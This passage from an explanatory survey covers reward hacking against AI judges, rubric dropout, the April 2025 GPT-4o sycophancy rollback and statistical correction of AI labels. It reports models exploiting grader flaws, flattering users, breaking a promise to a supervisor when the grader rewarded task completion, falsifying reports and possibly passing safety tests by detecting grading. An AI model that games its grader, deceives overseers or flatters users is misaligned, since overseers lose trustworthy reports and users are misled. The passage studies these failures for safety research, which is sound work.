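The better of two versions was off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the format run, where it was 82 steps late, though still within the range. The coding agent Claude Code, running on the same underlying model, was off by 33 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which judged a few responses from each of 16 points in training, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single well-wishing response looks normal, and only the change over time reveals the shortcut. The comparison covers only runs with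 hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

People played a limited role in this study. Five of its authors labelled 120 responses by how visible the shortcut was, without knowing which stage of training each came from. They were unanimous on 85. This supports the dates, but none of these labels measured quality. The experiments use the first AI judge's score as the "true" quality.

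### Two judges and a changing rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a cheap judge with a more expensive one, without planting any bias. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, so its score is the proxy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, supplied the gold score, a separate and presumably better estimate of quality. The team trained Qwen models on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the current policy's responses to questions that were not in the training data.

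The team tracked the proxy–gold gap, which is the proxy score minus the gold score, and the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. At step 600 of the largest model's medical run, the proxy judge accepted 87.7% of criteria and the gold judge accepted 48.7%, a gap of 39 percentage points. The overclaim fraction was 41.5%. The gap is smaller than this because the gold judge also accepted 2.5% of criteria that the proxy judge had rejected. Nearly all the disagreement therefore came from the proxy judge being too lenient.

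The proxy and gold scores both rose at first. In the medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to remove a random share of the criteria from the reward at every step. The reward becomes

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

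where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge says the response meets it and 0 if not, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is in use at that step and 0 if not. All the responses to a prompt face the same selection, so their scores remain comparable.

Suppose one response leads the others by meeting a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads by meeting four criteria with a weight of 1 each. With the full rubric, both lead by 4. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both lead by 2 on average, but the first response's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues give this as the motivation for the method but do not claim to have shown that it explains the results.

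The table gives the average gold score, in per cent, over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and test | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

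Dropping rubric criteria raised science scores by two to seven points. The medical gains were small and could be due to chance, since nearly every figure comes from a single run. The team repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other scored 23.1, which is no better than the full rubric.

Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The peaks hardly differed with and without dropout, so stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did. The full rubric's best science score was 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. However, a developer needs a gold score to know when to stop, while dropout requires nothing extra.

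Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria check for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain again came from the repeated medical setting, where ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair of runs.

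### Whether a biased gold judge could explain the divergence

The gold judge has biases too, so its falling score might not mean falling quality. Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed bias would shift the whole gold curve up or down by a constant, and could not bend it downwards while the proxy score rises. In symbols, the change in the gold score between two checkpoints is

$$\Delta G = \Delta q + \Delta b$$

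where $q$ is average quality and $b$ is the gold judge's average bias. If $b$ is constant, $\Delta b$ is zero and any fall in the gold score is a fall in quality.

The argument holds if a judge's error is constant, but it rarely is. The error usually depends on features of the response, and training changes how common those features are. Suppose the gold judge always deducts 10 points from responses that follow a rigid template. If the share of such responses grows from 10% to 80%, the judge's average bias lowers the gold score by a further 7 points, although neither its rule nor the quality of the responses has changed. The planted biases in Wang and colleagues' experiments grew in the same way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their claims would not hold if the bias depended on the distribution of responses.

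Their other evidence makes a real decline likely, at least on science. The gold judge's average bias would have to shift a great deal to explain a drop of 21.5 points. The late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science response from the full-rubric run reached the length limit, which anyone can verify without a judge. The medical decline was only a few points, which a change in the gold judge's average bias could explain.

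The test can also miss a problem when the policy fools both judges, because both scores rise together. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also fooled the gold judge, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. Using a gold judge from another company, as Yang and colleagues did, makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

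People did not grade the early or late responses in these experiments. Physicians wrote the rubrics for the medical test questions, but Claude decided whether each response met them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a standard closer to human judgment. Its gold score came from a panel of AI models. The researchers had calibrated the models' verdicts on single criteria to those of medical and science experts. Gains in the scores from a weak training judge did not appear in the panel's scores, and stronger training judges reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it. The researchers do not rule out errors that the panel shares with the training judges. The panel may also agree less with experts on responses from models trained to score well with a judge.

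Researchers usually leave out human graders because of cost. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards rose while quality fell in models that answer questions about images. They also measured quality with a stronger AI, explaining that they had thousands of samples to grade across hundreds of checkpoints. But testing whether reward and quality diverge requires only two checkpoints, such as steps 240 and 600, and the medical study of self-preference suggests that little more than a hundred blind comparisons would usually reveal a clear preference.

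### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

A perfect judge would still reward bad answers if the rubric gave points for them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this problem to adding up points across criteria. A policy trained on medical consultations could miss the one decision that mattered and make up the points with unrequested advice. In one emergency, its response didn't mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters in. After training, responses covered more of the rubric but were less appropriate when judged by separate criteria from physicians. Grouping the same rubric criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the loss.

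AI models now write many of these rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rubrics reward an answer for admitting that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Each task supplies a few documents and asks for a firm conclusion that they can't support. One task asks for the exact probability that a drug prevents an illness, although the documents report no prevention trials. A model's rubric for this task treated the absence of trials as proof that the probability was zero. An answer written to suit that rubric scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36.

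In the main test, eleven models each wrote rubrics for 150 tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, and a smaller Claude model scored it alongside a prepared honest answer. Opus 5 then checked its own answer against a list of claims that the evidence did and did not permit. A rubric failed if that answer made unsupported claims and still scored at least as well as the honest one. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks that Qin and colleagues had selected for difficulty, the rates were 36% to 98%. Adding an instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence lowered them to between 22% and 49% for the three models tested.

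The rates depend heavily on which AI does the final check. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the checker. Opus 5 found 15 failures, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol found 34. One of the benchmark's authors had rated 40 other answers without seeing Opus 5's verdicts, and agreed with it on 38. That is the study's only human test of the checker, and it can't settle the disagreements between checkers because it didn't cover those answers. Sol also found every failure that Opus 5 found, so the two disagree on 19 answers. A few independent readers could check those in an afternoon.

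The failure rates also describe a worst case, in which a strong model tries to exploit the rubric. In a milder test, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks. On five tasks, none of the answers was honest. On the other 13, the answer ranked best under the rubric was always honest. Rubrics written by a strong model can therefore be good enough for choosing among ordinary answers, but reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit their flaws than a choice among five answers is. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in a rubric before training begins, and a developer could combine this with dropout.

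### Models that learn to please the grader

The policies described so far each exploited particular flaws. A policy might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The model in Anthropic's auditing game seemed to do this when it exploited biases that nobody had trained it to exploit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for this tendency in four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a real training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

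A model that does what its grader wants usually does what its users want as well, so the team had to make the two conflict. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a certain habit and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For the other copy they swapped the preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show habit $f$:

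$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

A positive gap means that the model's output favors the grader's preferences over users' preferences. Contrasting the two matters because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may respond as if users share it.

The first habits were harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

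The team then created a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done | When the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

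In both cases, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the larger change is the drop to 9% when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It behaved well on that test because of what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

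This study needs no gold score because it counts what the model did. The team checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party. It also measured a large increase, from 33 to 86 points, in a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The main uncertainty is how far the result generalises, since it comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

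If later models behave the same way, correcting a judge's known biases will help less than it appears to. A policy that has learned only to praise itself should stop once the judge no longer rewards self-praise, but one that has learned to look for whatever the judge rewards will exploit another of the judge's flaws. The latter could also do well on a safety test because it detects that it is being graded.

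## The GPT-4o update and the overruled testers

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had learned to please its users, after some of the company's testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives the fullest first-hand account.

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained of unearned flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious reports, including one of ChatGPT endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

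### A reward built from users' ratings

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals. These signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A simple way to combine such signals is a weighted sum, like the one Gaebler and colleagues built from written criteria.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that its main reward signal had kept sycophancy under control and that these changes together reduced its influence.

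Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An invented example shows how such changes can favour flattery when combined. Suppose the original reward puts a candid reply 0.2 ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.08 towards flattery. The candid reply still leads by 0.12 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.04 after all three. If the two replies start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the three changes move the optimal policy's odds from about 7 to 1 in favour of the candid reply to about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the flattering one.

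OpenAI published no weights and called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite cause in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

People supplied these ratings, and software turned them into a reward, a step OpenAI doesn't describe. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that the company trained a reward model to predict a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a single response, whereas reward models usually learn from pairs of responses. He thinks this model was probably too easy to exploit. If so, the bias came from human judgements even though the training process was automatic.

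Unlike hired annotators, users who click the buttons choose when to rate, and they usually rate answers to their own questions. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the response. Someone who has just described their business plan has a personal reason to prefer the reply that praises it, while a stranger does not.

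### Four kinds of release evidence

Before a launch, OpenAI gathered four kinds of evidence. It ran offline evaluations, which test the model on a prepared set of prompts, and A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks".

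| Evidence | Who or what judged | Result for the April update | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mostly automatic scoring | Generally good | Sycophancy, which no release test tracked |
| A/B tests | Users, with software adding up ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it | Whether they liked it for good reasons |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly test sets for known harms | No reported obstacle to launch | Harm from agreeing too readily with an ordinary user |
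| Expert testing | OpenAI's model designers | Some said it felt slightly off | How common or serious the problem was |

The safety evaluations focused on malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress, and a poor result would not usually have stopped a launch.

The A/B test had a less obvious weakness. OpenAI had added users' thumbs ratings to the reward, and the test also measured them, so a model that had learned to win users' approval by flattering them would do well on both the reward and the test. The test gave real evidence that users liked the model, but little that their approval reflected its quality.

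It also measured reactions over a short period. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Months of flattering replies may leave someone with a badly mistaken view of their own ideas, even though a single one can be pleasant.

### Why OpenAI launched it

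Some testers raised what OpenAI calls "subjective flags" about a model that had good scores and popular replies. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the model because of those flags, and it launched the model, citing the positive signals from users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's engineers had narrowed many versions down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, one that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

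Lambert doubts that OpenAI set out to hook users. He says people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories have more immediate concerns than retention. He thinks researchers are used to improving whatever they can measure, and with perhaps hundreds of favourable signals, they can easily forget what those signals leave out. Both his account and the newspaper's could be true, since a return rate can influence a release even if nobody used it in training.

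A week after the release, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It said the testers had noticed a problem that its other measures missed, and that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. The later complaints don't prove that most users disliked the model, because people who post about a chatbot, like people who click thumbs-up, aren't a random sample of users. The stronger reason for calling the launch a mistake is that the model encouraged some users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans, and that sycophancy already violated the Model Spec.

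### How much the testers knew

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

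The two accounts may differ because the formal test reports left out what people were saying on Slack, or because OpenAI and the employees remember events differently. The difference affects the lesson, because OpenAI could have tested for excessive validation before launch if the testers had named it, but would have had to guess what a vague feeling meant.

Even if the newspaper's account is accurate, readers can easily give the testers too much credit in hindsight. The episode became famous because their doubts proved right, and OpenAI hasn't published how often similar doubts proved unfounded. Lambert notes that models often feel odd and that it can be hard to tell what, if anything, is wrong with one.

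Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 candidate models have a serious behaviour problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and about 27 of the 90 sound ones. Their unease would be informative, because 23% of the models they felt uneasy about would have a serious problem, compared with 10% of all candidates. But a rule that rejected every model they felt uneasy about would discard 27 sound models to stop 8 bad ones. Giving every tester a veto would be worse. If each of ten testers independently objected to 10% of sound models, 65% of sound models would receive at least one objection.

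### A rule that would have stopped the release

Under a better rule, when several testers independently say that a model feels wrong, the developer would delay it, without rejecting it, until someone had turned the complaint into a specific question and tested it. The delay would apply however good the model's other results were. This rule would have delayed the April release on either account, provided more than one tester had raised the concern. OpenAI's use of the plural suggests that more than one did.

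The test could have been small. OpenAI could have collected conversations in which users described a plan or a belief, and asked people who hadn't written the prompts which model's reply gave more unearned praise. By the calculation in the medical study of self-preference, little more than a hundred comparisons would usually reveal a clear difference. Asking them which reply they preferred might only have repeated the A/B result.

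The choice of comparison model would have mattered too. OpenAI replaced HH with a March version called GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said soon afterwards that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, and that OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by reverting to an even earlier version. If a test only checks whether a candidate is worse than the current model, sycophancy can grow slightly with each release, which a fixed limit prevents.

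In the invented example, the rule would delay 35 candidates out of 100, most of which would be sound. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so holding a third of them for a week each would add less than two weeks of delay a year. Even a short delay could do harm, because the update may contain fixes that users need, and a competitor may release first. Testers might also start objecting to any personality change they disliked.

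OpenAI could also have written a release test for every behaviour that its Model Spec forbids. Those tests would have detected the sycophancy without relying on anyone's intuition, and Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. But such tests cover only faults that someone has already thought of, so they would not have detected the goblins.

### What OpenAI has done since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

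- treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone
- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its offline and A/B tests
- give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase with interested users
- evaluate models more thoroughly against the Model Spec
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

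The clearest evidence on sycophancy comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts likely to draw out flattery, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, a random sample of the fast model's responses contained 69% less sycophancy than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less for paid users.

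This is a large improvement, and this time the A/B tests measured a fault as well as users' approval. OpenAI doesn't say who or what assigned the scores, or whether the same grader was used in training and testing. If so, the model may have partly learned what that grader overlooks. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that reducing blatant flattery is better in the short term, but warns that training against it may eventually produce flattery that users don't notice.

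Later releases put more emphasis on related harms. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update. Its standard safety tests have covered mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, since the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to the model's replies over a long conversation, so that problems can develop. Neither document gives a sycophancy score, and emotional reliance is a different measure, since a model can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

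OpenAI has kept its promise to say more about small updates, including where a new model did worse. Test results still conflict. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI launched it anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online tests.

This differs from April 2025 because the online tests looked for bad responses and the simulated conversations are deliberately extreme. Still, a small online test can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose a new model doubles the rate of dangerous replies from one conversation in 10,000 to two. In 50,000 conversations each, the old model would give about 5 dangerous replies and the new one about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI said its A/B measurements for GPT-5.1 had wide error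 bars for this reason.

With a newer method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI can look for such problems before releasing a model. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. It then searches the new replies for unwanted behaviour, including kinds it hasn't seen before, and estimates how common each kind will be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that in a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, among the small number of behaviours whose rate changed by at least half. In the full paper, the method's estimates were more accurate than assuming rates would stay the same in 8 of 11 cases. Replaying a single reply can't show how a user would respond to weeks of flattery.

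There is less evidence that human testers now have more influence. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant documents don't report expert testers' opinions or an alpha phase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, but OpenAI introduced these because of the model's hacking ability and autonomy. Commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

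In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had approved the April release and what score would have stopped it. Investigators may eventually find out. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for its records on sycophancy and user retention.

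## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

OpenAI's testers could tell that something was wrong with the April model, but their impressions didn't measure how far off a score was. A developer can estimate that error and correct for it using a random sample of human labels. The developer draws pairs at random from the full set, asks people to label them, and compares their choices with the AI judge's on the same pairs. The average difference, judge minus human, estimates the judge's bias, and subtracting it from the judge's result on the full set gives a corrected result.

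Human labels are essential because a judge's bias can't be identified from its verdicts alone. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a response may win because it is better or because the judge favors its presentation, and comparison data cannot separate the two. Any adjustment made without human labels relies on an assumption, such as how much length should count when a regression removes its effect, and a few trusted labels can test that assumption.

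### A worked example

Suppose an AI judge compares models A and B on 100,000 pairs of responses and favours A in 62% of them. People then label 1,000 of these pairs, drawn at random. On those 1,000, the judge favours A 61% of the time and people favour A 54% of the time. The judge overstates A's win rate by 7 points, so the corrected figure is 62 − 7 = 55%. As a formula,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j-\hat Y_j\right)$$

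where $\hat Y$ is 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if it picks B, $Y$ is the same for the human label, $N$ is 100,000 and $n$ is 1,000. The first term is the judge's 62% and the second is the correction of −7 points.

The human labels alone would have given 54%. The corrected figure is one percentage point higher because the judge favoured A slightly less often in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few of the pairs in which A does well.

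The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one random sample to another. Each labelled pair contributes a difference of −1, 0 or +1 to the correction. If the judge and people disagree on a share $d$ of pairs and the average difference is $b$, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-b^2}{n}}$$

The table shows two ways in which the same 7-point bias could arise in the 1,000 pairs.

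| Disagreement | Judge picks A, people pick B | Judge picks B, people pick A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 160 pairs | 90 pairs | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 85 pairs | 15 pairs | 1.0 point |

The 1,000 human labels alone also have a standard error of 1.6 points, so at 25% disagreement the developer could discard all 100,000 AI labels without losing precision. At 10%, the AI labels are valuable because the developer would need about 2,600 human labels to reach the same precision without them.

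More AI labels would hardly help in either case, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. The 100,000 AI labels contribute a standard error of only 0.15 points. Without the correction, the developer would report 62%, which is about 7 points too high, with a margin of error of only 0.3 points.

### Survey sampling and prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians worked out this formula fifty years ago. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces it to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. Statisticians often have some information about everyone in a population, such as administrative records, but can afford to interview only a sample. They use the interviews to measure the error in predictions made from the records, then correct the estimated total. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the same method to machine learning as prediction-powered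 inference, or PPI. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) connects PPI to two-phase sampling, in which researchers take a cheap measurement of many units and an expensive one of a few.

The corrected figure is right on average however bad the judge is, because the guarantee comes from drawing the sample at random. A bad judge only makes the result less precise, and a tuned version of the method, PPI++, limits even that cost:

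$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat Y}_N - \bar{\hat Y}_n\right)$$

It starts from $\bar Y_n$, the human result on the sample, and adds $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's average on the full set and its average on the sample. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the formula above, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human labels. The best $\lambda$ is close to the slope of a regression of the human labels on the AI labels. In the example with 25% disagreement, $\lambda$ is about 0.5, the estimate is 54.5% and the standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.4 points.

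Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the correction on real human choices from Chatbot Arena, the comparison site later renamed LMArena. They took between 414 and 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models and treated a random 10% as the human sample. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, they counted how often a 90% confidence interval contained the win rate calculated from all the human labels. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected interval never contained that rate. With the tuned correction, the interval contained it close to the intended 90% of the time in every combination.

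Its intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average, against 35 to 44 for the plain correction. An older method, which estimates the judge's two error rates and uses them to correct its labels, gave intervals of 76 to 96 points. But the usual formula gives an interval of about 23 to 26 points for 40 to 50 human labels alone, so the judges' labels apparently added no precision. The judges were weak on these pairs, and some of their verdicts were little better than guesses. The experiment is good evidence that the correction removes bias, but not that it saves human work.

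### How much human labelling a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the savings. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the AI and human labels, the best possible correction makes each human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. When the judge is no more accurate at its task than the evaluated model is at its own, this factor is at most two. A developer testing its strongest model with an older judge could therefore save at most half the human labels.

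The factor-of-two limit doesn't strictly cover a comparison of two similar models, where the win rate is near 50% and almost any judge agrees with people more often than that. The correlation formula still applies, and if the models are evenly matched and the judge's errors favor each equally often, $\rho$ equals twice the agreement rate minus one. A judge that agrees with people 75% of the time has a correlation of 0.5, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's labels give the same precision as about 1,330 human labels alone. Doubling the effective number of human labels requires about 85% agreement. Two people often agree only about three times in four, so a judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still save only a quarter of the labels.

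Experiments support this modest estimate. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the best possible factor stayed below two for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat.

Dorner and colleagues also showed why the correction is needed even when the agreement rate is high. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of items can still overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 points. If it overstates one model's score and understates another's, it can rank them wrongly even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers in place of the official key greatly changed the order of the ten best models.

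### One correction per model

If the judge's error differs between models, pooling the human labels and applying one correction to every model biases the comparison. Suppose the judge overstates model A's win rate against a common baseline by 7 points and model B's by 2, perhaps because A and the judge are related models. With equal numbers of labels for each model, the pooled correction is 4.5 points. This leaves A's win rate 2.5 points too high and B's 2.5 points too low, a bias of 5 points in A's favor.

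Mozer derives this error for experiments in which an AI scores two groups of texts, and shows that more labels don't reduce it. The pooled correction cancels out when the groups are compared, so the full difference between the AI's biases on the two groups remains. Correcting each group separately removes the error but requires a human sample from each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may not suit every model equally well. Different topics can also need separate corrections, for example when a judge favours markdown in maths but not in fiction.

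The judge must also stay the same. Mozer notes that providers often update their models without notice. If one version judged the human-labeled sample and a later one judged the full set, the sample measures the earlier version's bias rather than the later one's.

### Debiased DPO

A corrected win rate helps a developer choose between models, but the training labels are still biased. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss. Their method uses a large set of AI-labelled pairs and a small set of human-labelled ones:

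$$L(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\text{AI}}\ell(\pi;\hat Z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in\text{human}}w_j\left[\ell(\pi;\hat Z_j)-\ell(\pi;Z_j)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss on one pair, $\hat Z$ is the judge's label, $Z$ is the human label and $w$ is a weight. The first term is the DPO loss on the AI labels. The second term estimates how much the judge's bias distorts that loss, and it is zero where the judge and the person agree.

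Correcting AI labels with a small human sample works better than mixing human and AI labels. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 65% of the time, while people pick it half the time.

| Training labels | Average rate for the longer response | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 65% | 0.62 |
| Mixture, 20% human | 62% | 0.49 |
| AI labels with the correction | 50% | 0 |

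Mixing human and AI labels treats both as samples of one preference, so replacing 20% of the AI labels removes only 20% of the bias in the average. Mozer gives the same result for survey estimates. The correction instead uses the human sample to estimate the bias in all the AI labels, including those on pairs that no person has seen.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. The judge labels every pair that people have labelled.
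2. The developer calculates a weight for each of those pairs.
3. The weighted differences form the correction, which the developer subtracts from the DPO loss on the AI labels.
4. Ordinary gradient steps train the policy on the result.

The weights are necessary because the two sets of pairs may come from different sources. People may have labelled responses in an old public dataset, while the AI labels cover new responses from the developer's own model. The weight is a density ratio, which measures how much more likely the pair is under one source than the other:

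$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the source of the responses that the judge labelled, and $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is the source of those that people labelled. If both responses in a pair are twice as likely under $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ as under $\pi_{\text{human}}$, the pair counts four times. When the developer doesn't know these probabilities, a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart can estimate the ratio.

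On a disputed pair, the difference between the two losses equals the policy's score gap for that pair. The correction therefore keeps pushing the policy towards the human choice with the same force, whereas ordinary DPO pushes less as the policy learns a label. A policy that memorised a few disputed pairs could in principle lower the loss without limit.

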